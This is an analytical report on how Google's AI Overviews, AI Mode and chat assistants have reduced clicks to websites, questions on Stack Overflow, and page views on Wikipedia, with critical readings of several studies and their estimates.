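A remaining weakness is the experiment's comparison page. Before 2024, Google already answered some questions on its results page with short extracts called featured snippets. If Google leaves out the snippet when it shows an overview, removing the overview produces a page with neither, which Google might never have served. The experiment would then overstate how many clicks websites have lost since 2024.

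### Where the lost clicks come from

In the June version, Google put the overview at the top of the page in more than 87% of cases, which accounted for almost all of the effect. In the April draft, people made 0.32 clicks per search with an overview at the top and 0.60 when the extension hid it. When the overview was lower down, they made 0.68 clicks with it showing and 0.69 with it hidden. The first ordinary result lost the most clicks, falling from 0.23 to 0.12 per search when an overview was at the top.

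The experiment doesn't show that Google could restore the lost visits by moving overviews down the page, because Google chose the positions, as Agarwal and Sen acknowledge. People clicked often on results pages with a low overview whether or not it was visible, so these may have been searches where they wanted a website anyway. To find out, researchers would have to show the same overview in different positions to different people.

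The effect was also concentrated in informational searches, where hiding the overview added 0.26 clicks per search. The researchers detected no effect on navigational or transactional searches, but they had few with an overview to study. Based on the shares above, about 1,800 of the 68,089 searches were navigational with an overview, and about 500 were transactional with one.

Agarwal and Sen argue that websites will lose more visits as AI Overviews become more common. That is right if each new overview reduces clicks as much as the old ones did. But the reduction may be much smaller if the new ones appear mostly on searches for brand names, because someone looking for Nike's website will probably still open it.

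### Google's claim about the quality of clicks

Google has responded to complaints about lost traffic by saying its AI features send websites better visitors. In 2025 Liz Reid, who runs Google Search, said that the number of clicks was stable and their quality had risen. She has also said that overviews mostly remove "bounce clicks", where someone opens a page and leaves almost at once. Google has not released data to support this.

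The June revision tested the claim that overviews mainly remove worthless visits. If so, people who didn't see overviews should have made more of them. But in both groups, about 18% of visits ended within ten seconds and about four in ten clicks led back to the results page. Time spent on the websites did not detectably differ either.

Per 100 searches, people who saw overviews made 37 visits, about 7 of them very short, while people who didn't see overviews made 62, about 11 of them very short. The second group's 25 extra visits therefore included only about 4 very short ones. If all 25 had been worthless by this measure, about half of that group's visits would have been very short.

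Google could still be right, because the extension didn't record purchases, and a visitor who buys a product or subscribes to a newspaper is worth more than one who reads for two minutes. Sen also told Seufert that clicks on the links inside overviews were too few to analyse separately. People who click those links may be unusually interested, but at two or three per 100 searches they would have to be worth about ten times as much as other visitors to make up for the 25 that websites lose.

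At the start of December 2026, Google began to show website owners how many clicks they get from its AI features. Google says that half of the sites that appear in those features daily have a higher click-through rate there than in Google Search overall. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, checked a number of sites and found that most did not. A site's overall rate also includes pages that Google lists far down the results, where hardly anyone looks, so its rate in an AI Overview could easily be higher even if the overview reduced the site's visits.

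The new data could help site owners run their own tests. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) describes a site that opted out of the AI features to find out how many clicks they sent it. The estimated 21% is a much larger share than in the experiment, but it includes clicks from AI Mode and comes from a single site. The site's ordinary listings may also have gained some clicks after it opted out, so its net loss could be smaller.

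### Whether people miss the summaries

At the end of the two weeks, the researchers asked participants how satisfied they were with Google, how good its information was and how easy it was to find things. The two groups gave nearly identical average ratings, about 4 out of 5 on each question. Radsch concludes that overviews give users no benefit.

That goes too far, because the survey measures how people remember two weeks of searching, and most of their searches had no overview in either group. Agarwal told Seufert that an overview might make a search slightly more convenient without the person remembering it two weeks later. If each overview saved five seconds, people probably wouldn't raise their rating from 4 to 5, but if 41% of Google's roughly 14 billion daily searches had an overview, the total saving would be about 8 million hours a day. The survey also didn't test whether people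 found the right answer, which depends partly on how often overviews are wrong.

The experiment seems to rule out a large benefit to users from AI Overviews. Participants who had to use AI Mode gave ratings about one point lower, so the questions could detect a large change in how people felt about Google. If overviews had saved people a lot of effort, presumably more than a few would have noticed when the overviews disappeared.

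The fall in clicks is evidence for the other side, because many people who saw an overview evidently decided they didn't need a website. Agarwal thinks this is mostly because the overview is at the top of the page. People read whatever comes first and are satisfied with it, but they are equally satisfied when they get only links. One way to test whether people want the overview would be to put it behind a button and count how many press it. Agarwal suggested this design to protect publishers, but doubts Google would adopt it without pressure from regulators.

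### What happens in AI Mode

AI Mode probably sends even fewer people to websites than a results page with an overview does. In the April draft, people in the AI Mode group made 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.52 for people using Google normally and 0.64 for those whose overviews the extension hid. These averages cover all searches, with or without an overview. The researchers counted each conversation as one search, however many questions it contained, so AI Mode's figure is higher than it would be if they had counted each question separately.

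Agarwal and Sen treat these results as exploratory because many people left the group. Some removed the extension, and others installed another one that forced Google to show plain links. People who wanted to visit websites were probably the most likely to leave, which would make AI Mode's effect on clicks look larger than it is. The departures also make satisfaction with AI Mode look higher than it was, because the people who disliked it most had often left before the survey.

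The experiment also made people use AI Mode for everything, including finding a website whose name they already knew. Outside the experiment, people choose when to use it, and may do so for questions where they wouldn't have clicked much anyway. The low ratings are therefore a poor guide to what people think of AI Mode when they choose it.

A second randomised experiment, by Wang, Gleason and colleagues, found the same pattern in August 2026 with 1,100 participants (summarised in Lazuk, 2026, *Examining New Research, "AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals"*). Removing both overviews and AI Mode raised the share of searches that led to a website by 8.8 percentage points, and forcing people to use AI Mode lowered it by 18.8 points. AI Mode also reduced trust and satisfaction, and raised the use of competing search engines by 11.2 points.

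The first figure is close to what Agarwal and Sen found. Across all searches in their April draft, hiding overviews raised the share that led to a website by 10 points, from 40% to 50%. They also found a 10-point fall for AI Mode, much smaller than the other study's 18.8. This gap may come from how the two studies handled people who left and how they counted conversations. The effect of overviews on desktop searches is therefore fairly well established, but the size of AI Mode's effect is still uncertain.

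### Why other estimates differ

Before these experiments, the best-known evidence was the Pew study, which recorded the browsing of 900 American adults for a month. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to Google results pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link in the overview in only 1% of visits to pages that had one. They were also more likely to end their browsing session after a page with an overview (26%) than after a page without one (16%).

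Google objected to the study's method and choice of searches. Chapekis and colleagues say their data can't show that overviews cause people to click less, because overviews appear more often on long queries and on questions. They therefore used a statistical model that adjusted for the wording of each search and each person's habits. The odds of a click were still roughly half as high when an overview appeared, although the gap was narrower for longer queries.

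Among people in the experiment who used Google normally, searches with an overview averaged 0.38 clicks and searches without one averaged 0.63, a difference of 0.25. Overviews themselves reduced clicks by an estimated 0.23, so hardly any of the difference came from the kinds of searches that get an overview. This supports the Pew result, which came from the same kind of comparison, although the bias could have been larger in 2025, when Google showed overviews on far fewer searches.

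Agarwal and Sen's experiment and the Pew study found similar relative falls in clicks to websites. In the June version of Agarwal and Sen's paper, 27% of searches with a visible overview led to a website, compared with 46% when the extension hid it. Those shares are about three times as high as Pew's, but the relative fall was 41% in the experiment and 47% in the Pew study.

Much of the gap in click levels probably comes from Pew's method. Pew counted 91,121 visits to results pages for 68,879 searches, and looked only at the next page a person opened. The researchers also collected the results pages again on 10 and 11 April, weeks after many of the searches. If Google had changed the links by then, a click on an old link counted as leaving for an unrelated site. Pew also checked only the first three links in each overview, which helps explain why it found fewer clicks on overview links.

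Estimates from marketing companies vary more, partly because they measure other things. Ahrefs estimated in April 2025 that overviews cut clicks to the top-ranked page by 34.5%, and in February 2026 it raised the figure to 58%. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, an overview at the top of the page cut clicks to the first result by about 48%. The average cut for all websites was smaller, at 40%, because it includes searches where the overview appeared lower down the page and clicks hardly changed.

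Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, found that clicks per appearance in the results fell by 61% between June 2024 and September 2025 on searches with an overview. Because this is a comparison over time, it also includes the effects of everything else that changed in those 15 months, such as people taking some of their questions to ChatGPT. Seer found an even larger fall for advertisements, 68%, while the experiment found no change for them. Other changes to Google's pages may explain part of that fall, but the experiment recorded too few clicks on advertisements to rule out an effect from overviews.

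Studies of individual websites give still other results. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares English Wikipedia with its German and French versions, so its result applies to an encyclopedia rather than to the web as a whole. All of this evidence is of limited use for estimating the effect on phones. Radsch expects larger losses there, which is plausible because an overview fills more of a small screen, but the two figures that support a causal claim about 2026, 0.37 and 0.62, come from desktop computers.

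Some sites may even benefit. Google lists the adult communities on Reddit, a large discussion site, in its ordinary results but does not let overviews refer to them, so Zhang (2026) used them as a comparison group. Engagement rose in the communities that overviews could refer to, relative to the adult ones. However, the adult communities may be a poor guide to how the others would have grown, and engagement on Reddit does not measure clicks from Google. Wang and colleagues found that AI Mode reduced clicks to Reddit, so a discussion site could become busier while Google sends it fewer visitors.

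## Stack Overflow and other question-and-answer sites

When a question-and-answer site loses visitors, it loses the people who write everything on it, whereas a newspaper that loses readers can keep publishing for at least a while. Programmers posted 207,169 new questions on Stack Overflow in March 2014, the site's busiest month. They posted 109,120 in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 969 in September 2026.

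### Why published counts differ

These counts come from the Data Explorer, a public tool for searching the records of Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites to which Stack Overflow belongs. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives them as they stood on 24 October 2026. Other publications used the same tool earlier and got different numbers:

| Month | Count in October 2026 | Earlier counts |
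|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 207,169 | 207,204 |
| November 2022 | 109,120 | |
| December 2024 | 17,915 | 17,938 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 | 3,607 and 3,314 |
| June 2026 | 1,705 | 1,076 |
| July 2026 | 1,175 | 1,442 and 1,304 |
| August 2026 | 1,019 | |
| September 2026 | 969 | |

Most of the earlier counts come from an August 2026 PPC Land article. The December 2025 count of 3,607 is from Futurism's *Stack Underflow*, and the July count of 1,304 is from *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026), published by the Chinese business news site Huxiu.

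The Data Explorer counts only questions that still exist, so a month's total falls whenever a moderator or an author deletes one. That would explain why the July count kept shrinking, and the September figure will probably shrink too. The true peak in 2014 was also higher than 207,169, because people have had twelve years to delete questions from that month.

The counts for December 2025 and June 2026 were higher in the October figures than in August's, which deletion can't explain. Moderators may have restored some questions, or the query may have changed, but neither KIberblick nor PPC Land explains the difference. It matters for identifying a turning point, because questions rose by 34% from June to July 2026 in PPC Land's figures but fell by 31% in the October figures.

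Incomplete months have caused larger errors. On 5 January 2026, Slashdot's *Stack Overflow Went From 200,000 Monthly Questions To Nearly Zero* put the monthly total at about 300. PPC Land later counted 2,910 questions for all of January, or 94 a day, so 300 is roughly what the site received in the first three days. The October 2026 count of 808 covers only the first 24 days, and at the same rate the month would end near 1,040. That would be the third month in a row at around 1,000, so the decline may be levelling off.

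### The decline before and after ChatGPT

The number of questions asked each month on Stack Overflow had already fallen by 47% from its peak when ChatGPT appeared. The decline was gradual. According to PPC Land, people asked more than two million questions each year from 2013 to 2017, about 1.86 million in 2020, when the pandemic brought a brief rise, and 1.34 million in 2022.

Many programmers blame the site's moderation for its loss of users. Volunteers close questions that they consider unclear or that duplicate older ones, and any experienced user can vote a question down without giving a reason. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, 49% of which were closed, got no response or received a negative score without explanation. Huxiu dates the strict moderation from 2014, the year the number of questions peaked. *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025) also describes the loss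 of users as an old problem that ChatGPT made worse.

The site's success may be another reason for the decline in new questions. One thread can help everyone who later has the same problem, so a forum that answers questions well should receive fewer new ones each year, regardless of how its moderators treat users.

Neither reason explains why the decline sped up after 2022, because neither the rules nor the archive changed suddenly that winter. The number of questions fell by about 15% a year between 2020 and 2022, then by 41% in 2023, 49% in 2024 and 73% in 2025, when people asked 108,981. If the earlier pace had continued, people would have asked about 820,000 questions in 2025. This projection is crude, but only a very large error in it could explain the gap of about 700,000.

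The older problems probably made the later fall steeper. ChatGPT never closes a question as a duplicate, so beginners who disliked the moderation now had an alternative. Others switched for convenience. ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* quotes a freelance developer who used to visit Stack Overflow ten times a day and had not opened it for at least a month. The decline can also reinforce itself. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* notes that most of the site's visitors come from search engines. With fewer new questions, the archive goes out of date, search engines send fewer people to it, and fewer people ask questions.

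The acceleration in 2025 coincided with the spread of coding agents, AI programs that edit and run code themselves. In the site's surveys, summarised in Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), the share of developers who use AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. The share using agents went from 31% in 2025 to 59% in a smaller survey in April 2026. A programmer can ask a chat assistant instead of posting on the forum, but an agent may fix an error before the programmer has read the error message, so no question arises. Huxiu makes a similar argument about assistants built into code editors. None of the studies described below separates the effect of agents from that of chat assistants or from the forum's self-reinforcing decline.

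### The comparison with other forums

The best evidence that ChatGPT caused part of the fall covers the six months after its release. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with the Russian, Chinese and mathematics forums described earlier. They chose the mathematics forums because the free version of ChatGPT then scored in the bottom fifth on advanced high-school mathematics exams, so few people would have used it for university-level problems.

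A July 2023 preprint by del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs estimated that ChatGPT had reduced weekly posts (questions and answers) by 16% on average, and by about 25% by the end of April 2023. The published version, *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), starts its main comparison in January 2022 instead of January 2019 and estimates an average fall of 15%, reaching 25% after six months. Stack Overflow's weekly posts dropped by a third, from about 60,000 to 40,000. By this comparison, ChatGPT accounts for about three-quarters of that drop, and influences shared with the other forums in the comparison account for the rest.

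The estimates are imprecise. Given its margin of error, the preprint's 16% could be between about 5% and 25%. For questions alone, the preprint found a 12% fall, which was only weakly statistically significant.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call the 25% a lower bound because ChatGPT probably reduced posting on the comparison forums as well. That follows only if nothing else lowered Stack Overflow's post count more than the other forums' in those months. Stack Overflow banned answers written by ChatGPT five days after its release, and any posts that moderators deleted under the ban would have lowered the count even if nobody had taken a question elsewhere. These deletions might partly explain why the estimate for questions alone is smaller.

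The published paper also compares individual developers, using Stack Overflow's 2023 survey, which had 89,184 responses. Developers who used ChatGPT were less likely to visit the site regularly or to post on it than otherwise similar developers who didn't. The two groups' habits may have differed before ChatGPT existed, a limitation noted in the paper.

The design can't be extended to 2026, because Chinese programmers now have capable assistants too and the mathematics forums are no longer a useful comparison. The 25% figure applies only to the spring of 2023. How much of the 99% fall in questions since November 2022 is due to AI remains a matter of judgement, though the yearly totals suggest that AI caused most of it.

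### Why Reddit did not fall

*The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) compares Stack Overflow with Reddit's developer communities between October 2021 and March 2023. Visits to Stack Overflow and questions posted there fell, particularly on topics that ChatGPT handled well, while activity on Reddit showed no sign of decline. Burtch and colleagues suggest that Reddit's "social fabric" protected it, since people who visit a site partly for each other's company can't get that from a chat program.

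Ties between users are a plausible explanation for why the two sites fared differently, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect. People on Reddit also ask which job to take or what others think of a new programming language. These questions have no single correct answer, and Stack Overflow's rules exclude most of them. This difference in what people ask may explain the result, regardless of ties between users. A study that looked only at factual programming questions on both sites could test this.

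Other research on Reddit doesn't fit the social explanation well. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which newcomers posted more in factual communities after ChatGPT's release, while experts posted less in certain communities with many loyal members. If social ties were the main protection, one would expect experts in those loyal communities to stay active. Burtch and colleagues' data also end four months after ChatGPT's release, when Stack Overflow was still receiving most of its usual questions.

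### Which questions disappeared

Neha Sharma of the Wharton School and Simin Li of Tulane University studied 9.3 million Stack Overflow questions from 2018 to 2023. They counted a question as novel if its tags, the labels users attach to show a question's subject, had never appeared together before. According to Knowledge at Wharton, questions on familiar topics fell by 13.4% after ChatGPT's release, or 10,669 a month, while novel ones rose by 3.9%, or 1,672 a month. Seven months after the release, novel questions made up 40.9% of the total.

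These figures imply that without ChatGPT people would have asked roughly 80,000 familiar and 43,000 novel questions a month. The extra novel questions therefore made up for only about a sixth of the drop in familiar ones. A question with a novel combination of tags isn't necessarily difficult. A beginner's question about printing a list with a brand-new library may count as novel, while an expert's question about an obscure bug in the core of Python may not.

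Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, had an AI model sort 54,600 questions, 30 for each day over five years, into basic, intermediate and advanced. The share of basic questions fell from 33.5% before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years after its release, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%. The code in the questions also became more complex, although some of it may be more complex because an AI tool wrote it.

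Han and colleagues also found that the easy questions disappeared mainly from topics on which Stack Overflow already had a lot of material, such as loops and text matching. On topics with little material, the shares of basic and intermediate questions didn't detectably differ from their earlier trend. This is consistent with people no longer asking about the topics on which assistants had learned the most. The same analysis for 2019 to 2022 showed no such shift. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in early 2023, when posts about widely used languages like Python and JavaScript fell more than the rest.

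A rising share of advanced questions is easy to mistake for a rising number. Applying Han and colleagues' shares, which come from questions about Python, to the whole site's monthly totals gives a rough idea of the numbers:

| | November 2022 | December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new questions | 109,120 | 4,166 | −96% |
| Basic questions | about 36,600 | about 280 | −99% |
| Advanced questions | about 16,400 | about 2,200 | −86% |

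Advanced questions rose from about one in seven to more than half of all questions, but their number still fell by about six-sevenths. The novel questions that Sharma and Li studied must have collapsed as well. Even if all 969 questions posted in September 2026 were novel, that would be only about 2% of 43,000.

The hard questions have mostly gone from Stack Overflow too. Sharma told Knowledge at Wharton that people are left with the problems nobody has solved before, which was a fair description of the site in 2023 but no longer is. Some of the hard questions may have moved to other public places, such as the discussion pages that many open-source projects run on the code-hosting site GitHub. The Data Explorer doesn't count those, so the public has probably lost somewhat less than Stack Overflow has.

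Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, by contrast, found that the votes posts received hardly changed, and argue that ChatGPT was therefore displacing more than beginner-level or low-quality posts. The two findings are compatible because votes measure how useful readers find a post, and a basic question that thousands of people share can be among the most useful on the site.

### Newcomers, regulars and experts

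Early studies disagree about who left. Burtch and colleagues found that the decline in participation was mostly among newer users. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found similar declines among first-time posters and people with more than a hundred earlier posts. Part of the disagreement may come from how the studies define new users. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues classify users by their number of earlier posts, so somebody who registered in 2015 and first posted in 2023 is a newcomer in their data.

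Question-and-answer sites draw their later experts from newcomers. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) reports a study of seven Stack Exchange communities by Junlei Du and colleagues at Beijing Normal University. In communities whose questions AI handles well, people who joined after ChatGPT's release were only a little over half as likely as earlier newcomers to be taking part a year later, while the group of committed regulars hardly changed. Such a forum can look healthy for some time because the regulars still answer most of the questions, but it will be in trouble if they leave and nobody has replaced them.

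Kim and colleagues tracked all Stack Overflow users who had posted at least ten times in the year before ChatGPT's release, about 5% of active users. They called those who mostly asked questions consumers and those who mostly answered them producers. In the year after the release, consumers asked fewer questions and answered more, but had a smaller share of their answers accepted than before. Producers answered fewer questions and had a larger share of their answers accepted.

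Some of this would probably have happened without ChatGPT. People who mostly ask questions one year gain experience and answer more the next, and a group selected for an unusually active year tends to be less active afterwards. Kim and colleagues allow for earlier trends but have no comparison group, so they can't separate these changes from the effect of ChatGPT. Producers may also have answered less because there were fewer questions to answer, rather than because they lost interest.

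Researchers at the University of Auckland make the more worrying claim that experts are leaving. In *'Quality decays exponentially following AI arrival'*, Amir (2026) reports their claim that quality on such sites decays exponentially after AI arrives. This means that quality falls by the same fraction in each period, but that fraction can be large or small, so the term gives little indication of how much quality has been lost. Huxiu also reports that users with high reputation scores are leaving faster than before, and suggests that AI-written answers make it harder for them to get credit for their own work.

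This seems to conflict with the finding that regulars hardly changed and with the steady votes of early 2023. The seven communities may have kept their regulars better than Stack Overflow did, and experts may have left later, once few questions remained to answer. If experts are leaving, their departure matters a great deal, because producers were only 2.2% of users in Kim and colleagues' data.

### AI-written text in the remaining answers

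Stack Overflow still bans AI-written answers. Its moderators explained in December 2022 that such answers read well but were often wrong, and came in faster than volunteers could check them. Many other Stack Exchange sites announced similar rules over the following weeks.

Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, looked for signs that people used AI anyway. The study covers 3.8 million answers posted on 170 sites between January 2019 and March 2024, excluding Stack Overflow, which would have dominated the results. Liu measured how often the answers used 56 words that language models overuse, such as "crucial", "ensure" and "furthermore". From the second quarter of 2023, these words were about 14% more common than expected from their earlier trend. To check that this wasn't chance, Liu made 1,000 lists of ordinary words that had been equally common, and none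 rose by more than about 7%.

In 2021 and 2022, 5.6% of answers contained at least one of the 56 words, so a rise of 14% would amount to less than one extra answer in a hundred. The share of answers that people wrote with AI could be much higher, since an AI-written answer need not contain any of these words. It could also be lower if people have started using the words themselves after reading AI-written text.

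The telltale words became about 29% more common relative to the ordinary ones on the third of sites where people edited answers least, but no more common on the third where they edited most. This pattern depends mainly on how often people revise their own answers. It also appears among answers that nobody edited, so editors aren't simply removing the telltale words. Liu suggests that people on sites with a habit of careful revision may have used AI less, but the data don't record who used it.

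Kim and colleagues had an OpenAI model answer 54,575 Stack Overflow questions and measured how closely people's answers resembled the model's. Answers by consumers, the people who used to ask questions, became more similar to the model's after ChatGPT's release. This fits the idea that consumers now post AI-assisted answers, and it could explain why askers accept fewer of their answers. But Liu had earlier found that a popular similarity measure of this kind partly tracks text length, and that technical sites had seemed to converge after ChatGPT only because answers had grown longer. Longer answers could therefore account for part of the increase that Kim and colleagues measured.

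### Use and trust among developers

In 2026, 83% of developers asked where they look for answers named a search engine and 70% named an AI tool, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). In the same survey, 64% said they visited Stack Overflow less often for simple questions, and 16% said they visited more often to check what an AI had told them, a smaller share than a year earlier.

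These percentages may understate how far developers have moved away from Stack Overflow, because people who no longer use the site are less likely to fill in its survey. The survey had 89,184 responses in 2023, more than 49,000 in 2025 and 30,903 in 2026.

Stack Overflow (2026) also reports "a huge increase" in the share of respondents with some trust in AI's output, from 31% in its 2025 survey to more than 87% in 2026. The two figures aren't comparable, because the answer options changed. In 2025, people could say that they neither trusted nor distrusted AI. In 2026, 48% said they trust its output when they can easily check it, and another 16% said they trust it only for low-risk tasks. Many of these people would presumably have counted as neutral or distrustful a year earlier. Only 7% trust AI for many tasks, including important decisions.

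The question about general attitudes changed less from year to year, although its answer options also changed slightly. Favourable views of AI tools fell from 72% in 2024 to 60% in 2025 and stood at 62% in 2026. Developers were using AI far more while liking it somewhat less, so the collapse in questions posted doesn't show that they consider AI answers better than a human expert's. A quick answer that they can test by running the code is often good enough.

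### The company's reply

Stack Overflow responded to its critics in a blog post on 29 October 2026, which Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes at length. In the post, the company's senior vice-president of community argues that commentators have mistaken a change in how people reach knowledge for the disappearance of that knowledge. A developer may read an explanation in a code editor without learning that it came from a Stack Overflow post.

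This is true of the archive, whose roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers are still online, but much less true of new knowledge. Software keeps changing, and an archive that gains about a thousand questions a month will increasingly describe tools that nobody uses any more. According to the reply, developers also report asking more advanced questions. These do make up a larger share of the total, but there are far fewer of them than in 2022.

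The post makes a stronger case for the company than for the public site. Stack Overflow supplies its content to AI developers and signed a partnership with OpenAI in 2024. It also sells Stack Internal, a product companies use to collect and check their employees' knowledge. According to Techzine, the company says 20,000 organisations use it. Chief executive Prashanth Chandrasekar told ITPro that very few of the people who point to the chart of falling questions know the reality of the business. None of these claims includes a revenue figure, so they don't show whether the new products earn as much as the public site once did.

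Earning money from licensing is difficult for Stack Overflow because users publish their posts under Creative Commons licences, which let anyone reuse them if they credit the writer and share the result on the same terms. PPC Land argues that this gives Stack Overflow much less bargaining power than Reddit, and that new questions are now too few to be worth much as data. AI companies may still pay for convenience or legal certainty.

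Even if the business does well, the public may not benefit. What employees write in Stack Internal belongs to their employer, so a beginner can't find it through Google, just as they can't find someone else's conversation with ChatGPT. Stack Overflow for Agents, a new service still in testing, lets AI agents share solutions and check each other's. It could rebuild a common record of solved problems, but AI agents would write it instead of people.

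### Quora and Chegg

Quora, a general question-and-answer site, has responded differently. According to Huxiu, it has become a platform that offers AI models from several companies. These models compete with the people who write answers on Quora.

Huxiu reports that Chegg, which sells homework help to students, has lost 99% of its peak market value. Market value reflects what investors expect Chegg to earn, so the figure doesn't measure how many questions it lost. Some of the fall would have followed the return to classrooms anyway, since the peak came in early 2021, when universities were teaching online. Still, Chegg paid experts to write its answers and had no volunteers closing students' questions as duplicates, so its collapse is some evidence that a question-and-answer service can lose customers to AI without first driving them away.

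## Wikipedia's readers and editors

Volunteers write both Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, but AI seems to have damaged Wikipedia much less so far. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts the encyclopedia, reported in October 2025 that people were viewing about 8% fewer pages than a year earlier. Volunteers still make 324 edits a minute, according to the July 2026 New York Times article *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet*.

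### Why Wikipedia needs visitors

Wikipedia sells no advertising, so it doesn't lose money immediately when a reader takes an answer from Google or ChatGPT instead, but having fewer readers later reduces donations and editing. *Wikipedia at 25* (Henner, 2026), a personal essay by a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board, explains why. Almost all of the Foundation's income comes from individual donations, which it mostly asks for in banners on Wikipedia's pages. New editors have typically been readers who noticed a mistake and clicked "edit", and volunteers keep writing partly because they can see that people read their work.

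Only a tiny share of readers ever give money or edit. The Wikimedia Foundation (2026) published these estimates in its draft plan for 2026–27:

| Group | Estimate | What the Foundation counted |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly readers | 1.5 billion | Devices, as a stand-in for people |
| Donors | 7.7 million | Donors in the 2023–24 financial year |
| Editors | 273,000 | Average number of registered editors in 2024–25, plus 10% for people without an account |

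That is about one donor for every 200 readers and one editor for every 5,500. The true shares are probably a little higher, because someone who reads on both a phone and a laptop counts as two readers.

The kind of visits Wikipedia loses matters as much as the number. The Wikimedia Foundation says many people come for a single fact and leave. AI answers replace these visits most easily. These visitors may also be the least likely to become editors or donors, and if so, the damage would be smaller than the fall in page views suggests. However, fewer people would open the pages and notice errors in them.

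Wikipedia is also unusually exposed to changes at Google. According to the plan, nearly 90% of its visitors have historically come through Google search, and that traffic is now in "structural decline". The Wikimedia Foundation estimates that 5 billion people use Wikipedia's content in some form, including through search results and AI answers. It didn't measure this figure but, according to its notes, took 90% of the world's internet users, reasoning that most people use search engines and that Google often draws on Wikipedia.

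### Bots that look like people

The Foundation found the 8% fall in page views after improving its rules for detecting bots, programs that request pages automatically. In May 2025, bots designed to look human had made it seem that Wikipedia was receiving unusually many readers from Brazil. Before the change, page views had seemed to be holding up, as Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* explains. The figure compares March to August 2025 with the same months of 2024.

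The Foundation's chart uses the revised counts only from April 2025, so the size of the fall is uncertain. As an invented example, suppose Wikipedia had 100 human page views in 2024, plus 3 from disguised bots that the old rules counted as human. In 2025 it has 95 human views, and the new rules remove every bot. The count falls from 103 to 95, or 8%, although human reading fell by only 5%. If the new rules instead miss many bots, the true fall is larger than 8%.

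The New York Times reported a similar figure for late 2025, when human page views of the English edition, which receives about half of all views, were 8% lower than a year earlier. Here too, the improved rules may have been in force for only one of the two periods.

Henner reports that page views across all Wikimedia projects, excluding known bots, fell from 194 billion in 2016 to 177 billion in 2025. If the 8% fall held for the whole of 2025, the 2024 total was about 192 billion, and almost all of the decline since 2016 happened in 2025. But Similarweb's figures, which Henner also cites, show visits falling by 23% between 2022 and 2025. One explanation that fits both sets of figures is that people had been leaving for years, but the Foundation counted a growing number of disguised bots as people until it learned to detect them.

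The number of internet users rose from 3.3 billion to 6 billion over the same nine years, so page views per internet user fell from about 59 a year to about 30. Much of that drop happened before ChatGPT existed. Henner doubts that AI is the main cause and blames a broader change in habits, in which younger people scroll through short content and seldom search for an article. The essay offers little evidence for this explanation. Many of the new internet users also speak languages in which Wikipedia has few articles, which would lower the average even if young people's habits had not changed.

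### The same article in two languages

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan tried to isolate the effect of Google's AI Overviews. Google made them a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024, in Japan that August, and began showing them in the European Union in March 2025. Wikipedia has articles on the same subjects in many languages, so if overviews keep people from opening Wikipedia, the English article on photosynthesis should have lost visitors from search engines after May 2024 relative to the German one.

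The researchers matched 499,927 English articles with their German versions and 530,873 with their French versions. For each article, they used Wikimedia's published counts of monthly visits that came directly from search engines. The data run from December 2023 to December 2024, covering five months before the change and eight after it.

Their statistical model is a proportional version of difference-in-differences:

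*expected visits* = exp(α + δ + β × *English* × *After*)

Here α is an article's usual level of traffic in one language, and δ is the part of each month's rise or fall that both languages share. *English* equals 1 for English articles, *After* equals 1 for months from May 2024 onwards, and both are 0 otherwise, so β measures the change that happened only to English articles after the launch. When English was compared with German, β was −0.0561. Since exp(−0.0561) is about 0.945, English articles received 5.45% fewer search visits than they would have if they had followed the German trend. Compared with the French trend, the fall was 4.82%. The margins of error run from about 3% to 8% for German and 2% to 7% for French.

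The two estimates average about 100 million lost visits a month, or about 1.3% of English Wikipedia's page views. Pew Research Center reports that people viewed Wikipedia articles 1.9 trillion times in the past decade, 49% of them in English, which averages about 7.8 billion English views a month. People who arrive from Google often go on to other articles, and clicks between articles make up roughly 40% of Wikipedia's traffic. If the lost visitors would have clicked as much as everyone else, the total loss was about 2% of English page views.

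This estimate is much smaller than the 8% fall in 2025, so overviews as they worked in 2024 can't explain most of it. They may explain more of the fall now, because Google shows them on a far larger share of searches. The estimate also leaves out English articles that have no German or French version.

The 5% fall that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found is for all search visits to English Wikipedia, including those from countries without overviews and from searches that never showed one. It is therefore compatible with the 40% in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, which covers only searches with an overview.

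### Why the estimate fell from 15% to 5%

In February 2026, the first version of Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's paper estimated that AI Overviews had reduced daily traffic to English articles by about 15%. The August version replaces that figure with the two estimates of about 5% that Southern (2026) reported in September in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*.

One change is that the August version counts only visits from search engines, which an overview can prevent directly, while the February version used an article's total daily traffic. This change alone should have made the estimate larger. Overviews don't stop people from opening a bookmark, so they should reduce search visits by a larger percentage than total traffic.

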